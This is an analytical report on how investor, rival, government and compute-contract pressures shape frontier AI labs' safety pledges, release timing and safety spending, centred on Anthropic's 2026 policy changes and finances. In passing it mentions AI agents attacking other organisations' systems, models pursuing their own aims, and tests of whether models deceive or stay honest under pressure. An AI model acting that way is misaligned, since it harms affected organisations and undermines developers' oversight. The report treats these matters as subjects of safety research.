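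That reasoning holds for some dangers but not others. If criminals can already learn to make a weapon from a rival's model, a second model with the same information may add almost no danger. But the risk of accidents grows with each release. If each lab's model has an independent 4% chance of causing a disaster, releasing a second one raises the total chance from 4% to 7.8%, and releasing five raises it to 18.5%. A model that pursues its own aims is closer to this second kind of danger, because one company's failure to control its model doesn't make another company's model safer.

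These clauses are good evidence that labs plan around their rivals. They do not mention investors, although investors often supply the money that lets a rival release first.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy made a firmer promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if their growth outran the company's "ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The pledge covered releasing models as well as developing them, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

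Anthropic dropped this pledge on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from a more ambitious set of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following [...] unilaterally". Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. The table summarises those in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

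| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
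| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor presses ahead with weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the situation in which the old pledge would have mattered most. In April, Anthropic added the reminder that it might pause anyway, in one of four revisions that followed the February rewrite.

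Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic also said that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that some of the safeguards it expected to need were beyond what a single company could provide. The think tank RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

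Anthropic also argued that if a careful lab paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Nolan reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said stopping while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

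Critics thought the change removed the policy's main value. The critique *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concluded that the policy now contained "no commitments, only statements of intent", so people had to decide whether to trust the company's leaders. This is slightly overstated, because the promises in the table are real commitments, but Anthropic itself judges whether their conditions apply.

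*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that Anthropic made the change in the same month as it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It announced the funding 12 days before the new policy. Investors might have learned of the plan and welcomed it, but the timing does not show that they asked for it. Anthropic denied that it was giving in to market pressure, but a company would deny that even if it were true. The reasons it gave make sense without investor pressure, because leaders who want their lab to stay at the frontier would dislike a pledge to stop alone, however the lab was funded.

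An earlier, less well-known change came even closer to a launch. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to the model. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. The company said that few employees could steal a model and that they did not significantly affect the level of risk. This fits the prediction that labs will weaken a pledge when keeping it would delay an important model, but it does not show whether investors, rivals or customers made the launch date matter.

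The 2026 rewrite may have had little immediate effect, because Anthropic said that the situation it feared, in which careless rivals pull ahead of a lab that has paused, had not yet arisen. By November the question was more urgent. The threshold for automated research includes a doubling of the normal rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. If a normal year of progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, a doubled rate would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, because two years of progress would happen in one.

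*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders on 10 November that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold by itself. The promise to delay while in the lead would apply only if no competitor were close, and Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

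### Models that labs held back

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It let selected companies and other organisations use the model to repair their systems before attackers could find the same flaws. This is evidence that a lab under pressure sometimes holds back its best model. But Anthropic still raised $65 billion the following month, and investors may have been more impressed by a model too dangerous to sell freely than by an ordinary launch.

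The US government has also held models back. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most recent frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These cases show that a government can slow a release whatever investors want, but not what either lab would have done without government intervention.

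OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own tests is more informative, because the company seems to have made that choice itself. Amodei says Anthropic has also often given up revenue, or a large part of its lead, for its mission. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a more mixed account, in which Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company in the short term, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice.

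### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and Amodei (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei turned the idea into a three-step plan in September. First, labs would admit outside evaluators to check whether the labs were keeping their safety promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast they improve their models without checks. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. The second would need government support, partly because the law restricts what competitors can agree to. Mowshowitz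 found that in the S-1, too, Anthropic would go beyond admitting evaluators only if the whole industry did so.

White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reports that other developers backed the call, but governments could not agree on how to balance safety and innovation. Without that agreement, a promise that depended on everyone taking part required Anthropic to give up little at the time.

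In November Anthropic went further without waiting for the others, moving the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. Some reports, including Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026), described this as a pause in releases. But Anthropic delayed training, and a model that starts training six weeks late does not necessarily get more testing once it is finished. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic has also continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay".

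Anthropic has added a 14-day wait after training, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment. On 2 December it still listed the July version of its safety framework as current, so it had not yet written the wait into its main policy.

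Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced that it would delay its next model, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up 15.9%, which added roughly $260 billion to the company's value. The rise suggests that shareholders did not want speed above everything else. But rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and buyers may have been reacting to those or taking the delay as a sign of how powerful the next model would be.

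### Which pressures the evidence shows

| Case | Pressure that the evidence shows | Evidence about investors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Rivals, for speed | OpenAI raised $6.6 billion five months later |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | None clearly | Google did not need outside money |
| o3, April 2025 | Rivals and customers, for speed | OpenAI had announced a $40 billion round two weeks earlier |
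| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Customers, for speed | The same round, four weeks earlier |
| Narrower security standard, May 2025 | None clearly | None |
| End of the pause pledge, February 2026 | Rivals, with little government action to restrain them | Anthropic had announced a $30 billion round 12 days earlier |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fear of misuse, for caution | Anthropic raised $65 billion the next month |
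| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Government, for caution | None |
| Delayed training, November 2026 | Critics and safety concerns, for caution | Shares rose |

Several of these events happened close to a funding round, but funding rounds were frequent. Anthropic raised large sums five times between March 2025 and November 2026, or about once every five months, so a random date in that period had roughly a 40% chance of falling within a month of a round.

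No public evidence shows an investor asking for an earlier launch. This is only weak evidence that investors had no influence, because executives who know that their company's valuation depends on its lead may hurry without being asked. The evidence of pressure from rivals is much more direct, especially for GPT-4o, which OpenAI reportedly timed to beat a particular competitor's event. In late 2025, Altman also declared a "code red" inside OpenAI after Google released Gemini 3, and the company launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 29 days after GPT-5.1. It is unclear whether OpenAI shortened its safety tests to do so.

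### What the comparison with Google can show

Google depends less on outside money than OpenAI or Anthropic, yet it released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, while OpenAI shelved one model and Anthropic put off training another. We would expect the opposite if dependence on outside capital were the main cause of haste. Google's late model card in 2025 also shows that having a rich parent company does not guarantee careful disclosure.

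The comparison cannot rule out an effect from investors, since Google has shareholders and competes with labs that investors finance. Google also has its own chips, and a lab with plenty of compute can run many tests at once. OpenAI had particular reasons for caution after its agents attacked other organisations' systems.

Counting releases is a rough measure. A release may be limited at first, as when Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, October 2026). Related models can also share much of their training and testing, so four launches may involve much less than four separate rounds of work. A fairer comparison would measure the time between finishing a model and releasing it, and how much testing the lab did in that time. OpenAI disclosed that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it,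 but labs seldom give such dates for newer models.

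## What long-term computing contracts oblige a lab to do

Cloud companies and landlords expect regular payments for years, whereas shareholders cannot demand their money back on a fixed date. A compute commitment could therefore push a lab to release models sooner, even if its rivals were slow and its investors patient. The pressure depends on when the payments fall due, whether the lab can cancel them and how fast its revenue grows.

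### The terms of a commitment

Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. If a lab promises to spend at least $100 million a year with a cloud company but uses only $70 million of computing, it still owes the other $30 million, a payment known as a true-up. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon work this way. SpaceX gave Anthropic much looser terms in May 2026, according to a passage of SpaceX's S-1 that Willison (2026) quotes.

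| Supplier | Minimum payment | Period | If Anthropic wants to use less or leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays the difference, and can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel if Microsoft breaks the contract, or drop any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
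| SpaceX (May agreement) | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

News reports such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) valued the agreement over its full term. But Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so it is only ever bound to pay about $3.75 billion. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic another $3 billion to $5 billion. SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic, can also end the agreement.

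Payments generally begin when the supplier hands over the capacity, so a late data centre postpones the bill but leaves the lab short of chips. Long commitments are risky, but a lab with too few of them may have to buy compute at short notice. Rijo reports that the short-notice compute behind Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss cost $5.0 billion, at much higher prices than the company pays under long contracts. A $2.0 billion charge for matching donations added to that loss.

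Leases for chips usually last about five years, while some of Anthropic's power deals last 20, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has leased Anthropic a site in Kentucky for 20 years. Chips go out of date much sooner, so a lab with a long lease on a building has to keep buying or renting new chips to use it.

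### Who borrows the money

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, it had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies will own most of the property and equipment it uses, and many of them borrow to pay for it.

In one such deal, described by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed to lease more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs, for five years. A company set up for the purpose, AI XPV Platform, borrowed $34.5 billion to buy the equipment from investors led by funds that Apollo manages. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the debt. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt, which lowered the interest rate, but not the other $4.5 billion.

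If Anthropic stopped paying, the lenders would have a claim on the chips. But Anthropic would be most likely to stop when demand for AI was weak, which would also make used chips hard to sell. Broadcom would bear much of the loss, and lenders without its support would bear some too. Lenders to telecom companies took a similar risk in the 1990s, when they counted on customers who did not arrive.

Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported during negotiations that the deal's designers meant to keep the debt off Anthropic's balance sheet. American accounting rules require a tenant to record a lease as a liability only once the lease starts, so Anthropic could report total liabilities of $117.5 billion at the end of June, a small part of what it had promised to pay.

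### Why the published totals differ

Anthropic's October S-1 described its main contracts but left the total blank. Journalists and analysts added up the contracts and got different totals.

The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) counted more than $530 billion in agreements for computing services and equipment leases over the next eight to ten years, mainly with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom and SpaceX. The agreements with the first four came to about $431 billion at the time. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the SpaceX deals at up to $120.5 billion, which would bring the total for all five to $551 billion.

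Forlini's own total of $542 billion to $567 billion consists of $417 billion in signed contracts and $125 billion to $150 billion for Google chips that Anthropic expects to use from 2028 to 2031.

Mowshowitz's review of the filing and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, both give a figure of about $800 billion, which Parekh reached by adding up the deals by partner. It includes $161 billion of chip leases through Broadcom. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports at least $475 billion of cloud contracts, including those with smaller suppliers such as Nscale and Lambda. Adding the later Google chips to these two amounts gives $761 billion to $786 billion, so the $800 billion figure probably counts all three.

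On 2 November, Anthropic supplied the missing total for its compute commitments, $895.4 billion. By 10 November the total was $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The later figure is the best one to use because it comes from the company and includes contracts signed after September. It excludes the later Google chips, which would take the total past $1 trillion.

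### OpenAI's plans and SpaceX's position

The $1.4 trillion that Altman announced for OpenAI was a plan, and only part of it was under contract.

| Date | Figure | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $500 billion over four years | Stargate, a project with SoftBank, Oracle and others to build data centres in the United States |
| October and November 2025 | About $1.4 trillion over eight years | More than 30 gigawatts of computing capacity from all suppliers |
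| February 2026 | About $600 billion by 2030 | OpenAI's target for its total spending on compute, as CNBC reported |

On an annual basis, the February figure is a cut of about 31%. Spread evenly, $1.4 trillion over eight years is $175 billion a year, and $600 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030 is $120 billion a year. The total fell by more, 57%, because the February figure covers fewer years.

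OpenAI cut its plans but not its contracts. In 2025 it reportedly agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle, and it announced purchases of $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. In February 2026 it added $100 billion to the Amazon contract, bringing the total for the three companies to $688 billion, some of which falls after 2030. Much of the rest of the $1.4 trillion depended on looser agreements with chip companies, which a lab can drop much more easily than a signed contract. Parekh expects OpenAI to list in 2027. Until it publishes an S-1, outsiders cannot check its obligations as they can check Anthropic's.

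SpaceX's AI division runs its own large data centres, so the total of its rental contracts would be a poor measure of how much it has at stake. It has also borrowed through a separate company. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that xAI, as the division was then known, was arranging $20 billion for Nvidia chips this way, including up to $12.5 billion of debt. But SpaceX now rents capacity to Anthropic, which shows that a lab with more chips than it needs can sometimes pass the cost on to a rival.

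### Whether Anthropic's revenue covers its bills

If Anthropic paid $800 billion for compute evenly over eight to ten years, it would owe $80 billion to $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, so compute alone would cost more than it takes in.

Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and expects $451.6 billion of the total to come due before the end of 2030. Payments would therefore rise to an average of about $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. The remaining $449 billion is spread over the years to 2045, at about $30 billion a year.

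Anthropic's customers have made far smaller commitments to it. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, and that in June Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. The company told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its own commitments.

Anthropic's compute cost 160% of its revenue in 2025 and 48% in the second quarter of 2026. The ratio rose to 58% in the third quarter, when the compute bill grew by 77% and revenue by 47%. To keep the ratio there while paying $70.7 billion for compute over the coming year, Anthropic would need about $122 billion in revenue, or growth of about 25% a quarter. That would be demanding for most companies, but it is roughly half of Anthropic's third-quarter growth rate.

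Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion from its banks. The listing raised a further $81.3 billion.

The company's costs other than compute are about $23 billion a year, excluding the donation charge. If its revenue stopped growing, it would spend about $26 billion more than it took in during the first year, and about $72 billion more in each year after that. Its cash would last until about spring 2030 if it received all the money from the listing, or until early 2029 without the listing. The cash would run out sooner if revenue fell, and later if the company deferred rent to Broadcom.

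Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low forecast for growth, near the 10th percentile. If its forecasts are accurate, demand would fall short of that level about one time in ten. Anthropic is therefore some years away from having to rush out a model to pay its computing providers, though investors are likely to react long before the cash runs out.

### What a month's delay could cost

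A lab faces pressure from both its computing bills and the revenue it gives up by waiting. Anthropic told investors in October that its revenue had grown 45% in the third quarter, or about 13% a month, compounded.

Suppose that only new models cause this growth, so holding back the next one for a month stops growth for a month. Revenue then follows the same path as before, but one month late. If monthly revenue starts at R and grows at a rate g, the loss over the next n months is:

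Loss = R × ((1 + g)ⁿ − 1)

With R at about $5.7 billion, the loss depends heavily on how fast the company would otherwise have grown.

| Growth per quarter | Lost in the first month | Lost in the first three months | Lost in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | $0.75 billion | $2.6 billion | $19 billion |
| 25% | $0.4 billion | $1.4 billion | $8 billion |
| 10% | $0.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $3 billion |

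The $19 billion is far more than the $500 million that four extra weeks of testing cost in the earlier example, where a new model raised revenue once, by a tenth. The larger figure is based on the assumptions that the lab never catches up and that growth continues at the same pace for a year.

It also assumes that nothing else makes revenue grow. If half of the growth came from existing customers finding more uses for the models they already have, the first-year loss would be about $10 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in its third quarter, when several of its new models were unpopular, but it still rose by 47%, which suggests that other causes matter a good deal.

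Take-or-pay terms make waiting a little more expensive, because the lab must pay for computing even when it has fewer customers to serve. In the first half of 2026, the computing used to serve customers cost Anthropic about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. Under a take-or-pay contract, Anthropic would lose the full dollar for each dollar of revenue it gave up by waiting, rather than 85 cents, unless it found another use for the chips.

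Delaying a model release costs a lab more when its revenue is growing fast, which is also when it can most easily afford the loss. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% a quarter, it would take in about $187 billion over the coming year, twice the roughly $93 billion it needs for compute and other costs. A delay would cost it $19 billion, and it would still have far more than it needs. At 10% growth, it would take in about $87 billion, which would not cover those costs even if every model came out on time. A delay would cost only $3 billion, but executives might find that loss much harder to accept.

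### Suppliers that are also investors

Chip and cloud companies often invest in the labs that buy from them, which is called supplier finance. Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of new shares in a lab, and the lab spends the money on that company's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chip company gets its $10 billion back and reports it as sales. In effect, it has exchanged $3 billion of chips for shares priced at $10 billion. If the lab fails, the chip company loses a customer and its shares become worthless.

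Critics call such deals circular because the money suppliers put into a lab appears to return to them as payment for computing. In Anthropic's case, the suppliers' money covers only part of the computing bill.

| Supplier | Finance for Anthropic in recent deals | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Finance as a share of payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more | At least $110 billion | Up to 23% |
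| Google | About $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more | At least $121 billion | Up to 33% |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent | About $161 billion | Up to 26% |

Even if these suppliers provide everything they have offered, Anthropic must get at least two-thirds of what it owes each of them from customers or other investors.

Supplier finance also ties the share prices of labs and their suppliers together. If a cloud company owns 10% of a lab worth $1.5 trillion and the lab's value falls by a third, the cloud company loses $50 billion. Its investors may also start to doubt its contracts with the lab, which can be a large part of its future business. Anthropic's $110 billion commitment, for example, is about 19% of the unfilled orders at Amazon's cloud business. After such a fall, lenders may charge more to finance the next data centre, which would leave every lab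 with less capacity or higher rent.

Investors saw some of this dependence in January 2026, when Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in commercial orders. Microsoft's shares fell by 10% the next day, although investors were also worried about its heavy spending and slower cloud growth.

Anthropic is now large enough to affect other companies in the same way. Kelvin Wong, a market analyst, thinks a lasting fall in its shares could make investors reconsider the value of AI companies in general (Xinhua, *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO*, 2026). But share prices do not always move together. US share indexes reached seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's successful debut (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

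A supplier that owns shares in a lab has some reason to help it when it is in trouble, since forcing the lab to pay could destroy the value of those shares. The supplier may also compete with the lab. Anthropic warned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short. None of them needs Anthropic to use its computing for more powerful models, because they earn the same rent from chips that run safety tests. But Google can tie part of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, which favours work that brings in sales.

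### Debt overhang

Stewart Myers's *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977) explains why a company with large debts may turn down worthwhile investments, a problem called debt overhang. Shareholders pay for the investment, but if the company is close to failing, much of the benefit goes to its creditors.

Suppose a lab owes 100 and has an even chance of being worth 150 or 70. Its shareholders could spend 10 on safety work that would prevent accidents and make the lab worth 16 more in either case. The work is worth more than it costs. But in the bad case, the lab would be worth 86, still less than it owes, so the creditors would get all of the extra 16. The shareholders would gain 16 only half the time, or 8 on average, so they refuse to spend 10.

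In general, shareholders will pay only if:

V − I > ΔD

V is the value the investment adds, I is its cost, and ΔD is how much it raises the value of the creditors' claims. In the example, V − I is 6 and ΔD is 8. If the lab owed only 60, it could repay its debts in either case, so ΔD would be zero and the shareholders would go ahead.

A lab with a debt overhang can neglect safety without wanting to gamble. This differs from risk-shifting, in which shareholders choose a gamble because others bear the losses. The neglect would be worse if most of the benefit of safety spending went to the public, because neither shareholders nor creditors would take that benefit into account.

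Anthropic does not currently have an overhang problem. Investors value its shares at more than $1 trillion knowing about its commitments, so they must expect it to pay its bills and have something left over. A compute commitment is also less of a burden than an ordinary debt of the same size, because the lab gets computing in return for each payment. Overhang would be a serious concern only if Anthropic's expected revenue fell so far that the capacity was worth much less than the rent.

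Myers noted that companies can reduce the problem by borrowing for shorter periods or renegotiating with their creditors. Five-year chip leases therefore cause less of the problem than 20-year power deals, and suppliers that own shares in the lab may be more willing than other creditors to renegotiate.

### Whether safety work loses its compute first

A lab that has to save money cannot easily cut payments it has promised to make, but it can cut staff, new projects and compute rented at short notice. Safety research is vulnerable because it rarely brings in sales soon, and research into better models is vulnerable too when its results are years away. OpenAI pledged 20% of its compute to one safety team and did not deliver it, which shows that safety research can lose out even when a lab is not short of cash.

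But fixed payments can make safety research cheaper. If customers leave, the lab has already paid for the chips they were using, and running safety tests on them costs little more than leaving them idle. The lab can use the same chips to train a model, serve customers or look for signs that a model is deceiving people. It could then have more compute for safety than before but too little money to pay the researchers who would use it. It would be tempted to rent the spare chips to someone else, as SpaceX does, or to train its next model on them to try to win customers back.

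When business is good, labs have plenty of money but too few chips, so safety tests compete with paying customers for computing capacity. The contracts now starting will ease that shortage if suppliers deliver on time and demand does not grow faster than supply. Safety teams would benefit only if managers gave them some of the new capacity.

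## How much labs spend on safety and whether it grows with their capital

No frontier lab regularly publishes its safety spending. Anthropic has disclosed how much of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to a single safety team, then fell far short. Otherwise, outsiders mostly have to rely on counts of researchers and papers.

### What the labs disclose

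Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research took about 12%. The two figures may overlap because Claude does some of the safety research.

If Anthropic's $9.7 billion of research and development costs for the first half of 2026 were all compute and the July week was typical, safety work used about $580 million of compute in six months, or close to $1.2 billion a year. Salaries would add to that. But one week is a small sample, since a big training run would lower safety's share while it lasted and a round of tests before a launch would raise it.

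Anthropic's S-1 does not appear to report safety spending separately. Mowshowitz reviewed the filing section by section and drew ten main conclusions, none about the size of a safety budget. US accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs but not to break them down by purpose. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) measures the company's progress towards five goals, the first being to solve the technical problems of AI safety. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith", and a yearly figure for safety spending would help readers judge for themselves.

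The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a non-profit, asked labs how many full-time technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number, which was "10+".

| Lab | Safety budget or compute | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 6% of research compute in one week of July 2026 | Named its teams but gave no number |
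| OpenAI | No current figure | Named its teams but gave no number |
| Google DeepMind | No figure | No number |
| Meta | No figure | Named its teams but gave no number |
| xAI | No figure | Did not answer; the institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team |

Former and current staff have disclosed a few figures on safety staffing, though these are now old. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of OpenAI's roughly 30 long-term AI safety researchers had left, leaving about 16. That same month, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that their safety and alignment group had grown by 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024. In 2025 the researcher Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety, whereas Anthropic alone now employs more than 5,000 people in total.

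Headcount will become a less useful measure of safety effort as AI takes over more of the work, because a safety team could stay the same size and do much more if it got more compute. But companies have become more secretive about compute. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, and compute was one of the areas with major gaps.

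### What the labs produce

The Future of Life Institute also counts each lab's published research on preventing extreme risks from AI.

| Lab | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Published safety research has clearly not kept pace with the labs' money. Anthropic's output of safety papers nearly doubled in 2025, while its revenue grew twelvefold. Google DeepMind published fewer each year from 2023 to 2025, although its parent company remained very profitable. However, paper counts are only a rough guide to spending, because a paper can cost thousands of dollars or millions and labs keep some of their work private. The institute also took over the count of papers from another researcher in mid-2025, so the later figures may not be fully comparable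 with the earlier ones.

The institute's grades show a similar pattern. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Anthropic stayed at C+ overall, Google DeepMind stayed at C, and OpenAI fell from C+ to C. No lab scored above D+ on plans for preventing existential catastrophe. Anthropic raised $95 billion in the first five months of 2026 without improving its grade. However, the seven expert reviewers judged safety practices rather than budgets, and more capable models need better safeguards to earn the same grade.

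### Work that is both safety and product

Safety work is hard to separate from product development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them worried about the dangers of advanced AI, published a method for training AI on human feedback. People compare two of a system's attempts at a task, and the developer trains the system to produce the kind they prefer. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a language model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size without this training. ChatGPT, which used the same method, became OpenAI's first major commercial success. A lab could honestly record the cost of such training as spending on either safety or product development.

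Suppose a lab has a budget of $20 billion. It spends $0.4 billion on alignment research, $0.6 billion on security and preventing misuse, and $1 billion on training its models to follow instructions and answer truthfully. Safety spending is 2% of the budget if only the research counts, 5% if security and misuse prevention count too, and 10% if all three count. The lab could choose whichever figure suited its audience, or switch from the narrowest definition to the broadest and appear to have increased its safety spending fivefold.

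Staff numbers have the same problem. A broad count might include both people who study whether models deceive their developers and content-safety staff, many of whom technology companies laid off in 2022 and 2023.

Test results do not solve this problem either. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether safety tests measure anything other than how capable a model is. They combined dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into the single measure of general ability that best explained the differences between models. They then checked how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched their ranking by general ability. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relationship.

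Scores on many of the safety tests correlated strongly with models' general ability and training compute. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A lab could therefore train a larger model, do no extra safety work, and present the higher score as progress on safety. Ren and his co-authors called this "safetywashing" and argued that safety researchers should concentrate on goals that aren't already met by improving general ability.

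Because of the correlation, the score cannot show how much of the improvement came from safety work. The improvement may still be real, since a model that knows more may mislead people less often. The study also covers models that are now more than two years old. In 2025 Ren and others tried to fix the correlation problem with a test called MASK, which first establishes what a model treats as true and then pressures it to say something else. More capable models were generally more accurate, but they were not more honest under pressure.

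Ren's work suggests that a safety budget is better judged by how much of it funds work that customers would not pay for, such as checking models for hidden aims.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out, within four years, how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years. The team needed compute more than most safety teams do because it planned to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on a very large scale.

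The promise covered only a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not a fifth of everything it would buy later. In January 2026 Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If "secured" meant the capacity in use in 2023, the team could expect at most 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of OpenAI's total in 2025.

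OpenAI did not deliver even this 20%. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total never came close to 20%. It was never clear how OpenAI would calculate the 20% or spread it over the four years. When Leike resigned that month, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

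OpenAI had enough money, but chips were scarce and it needed them to serve ChatGPT's users. Sutskever had also lost influence inside the company after he helped remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, because Altman returned within days. Customer demand and internal politics could therefore explain the broken promise without any pressure from investors.

### Closed teams and dismissed researchers

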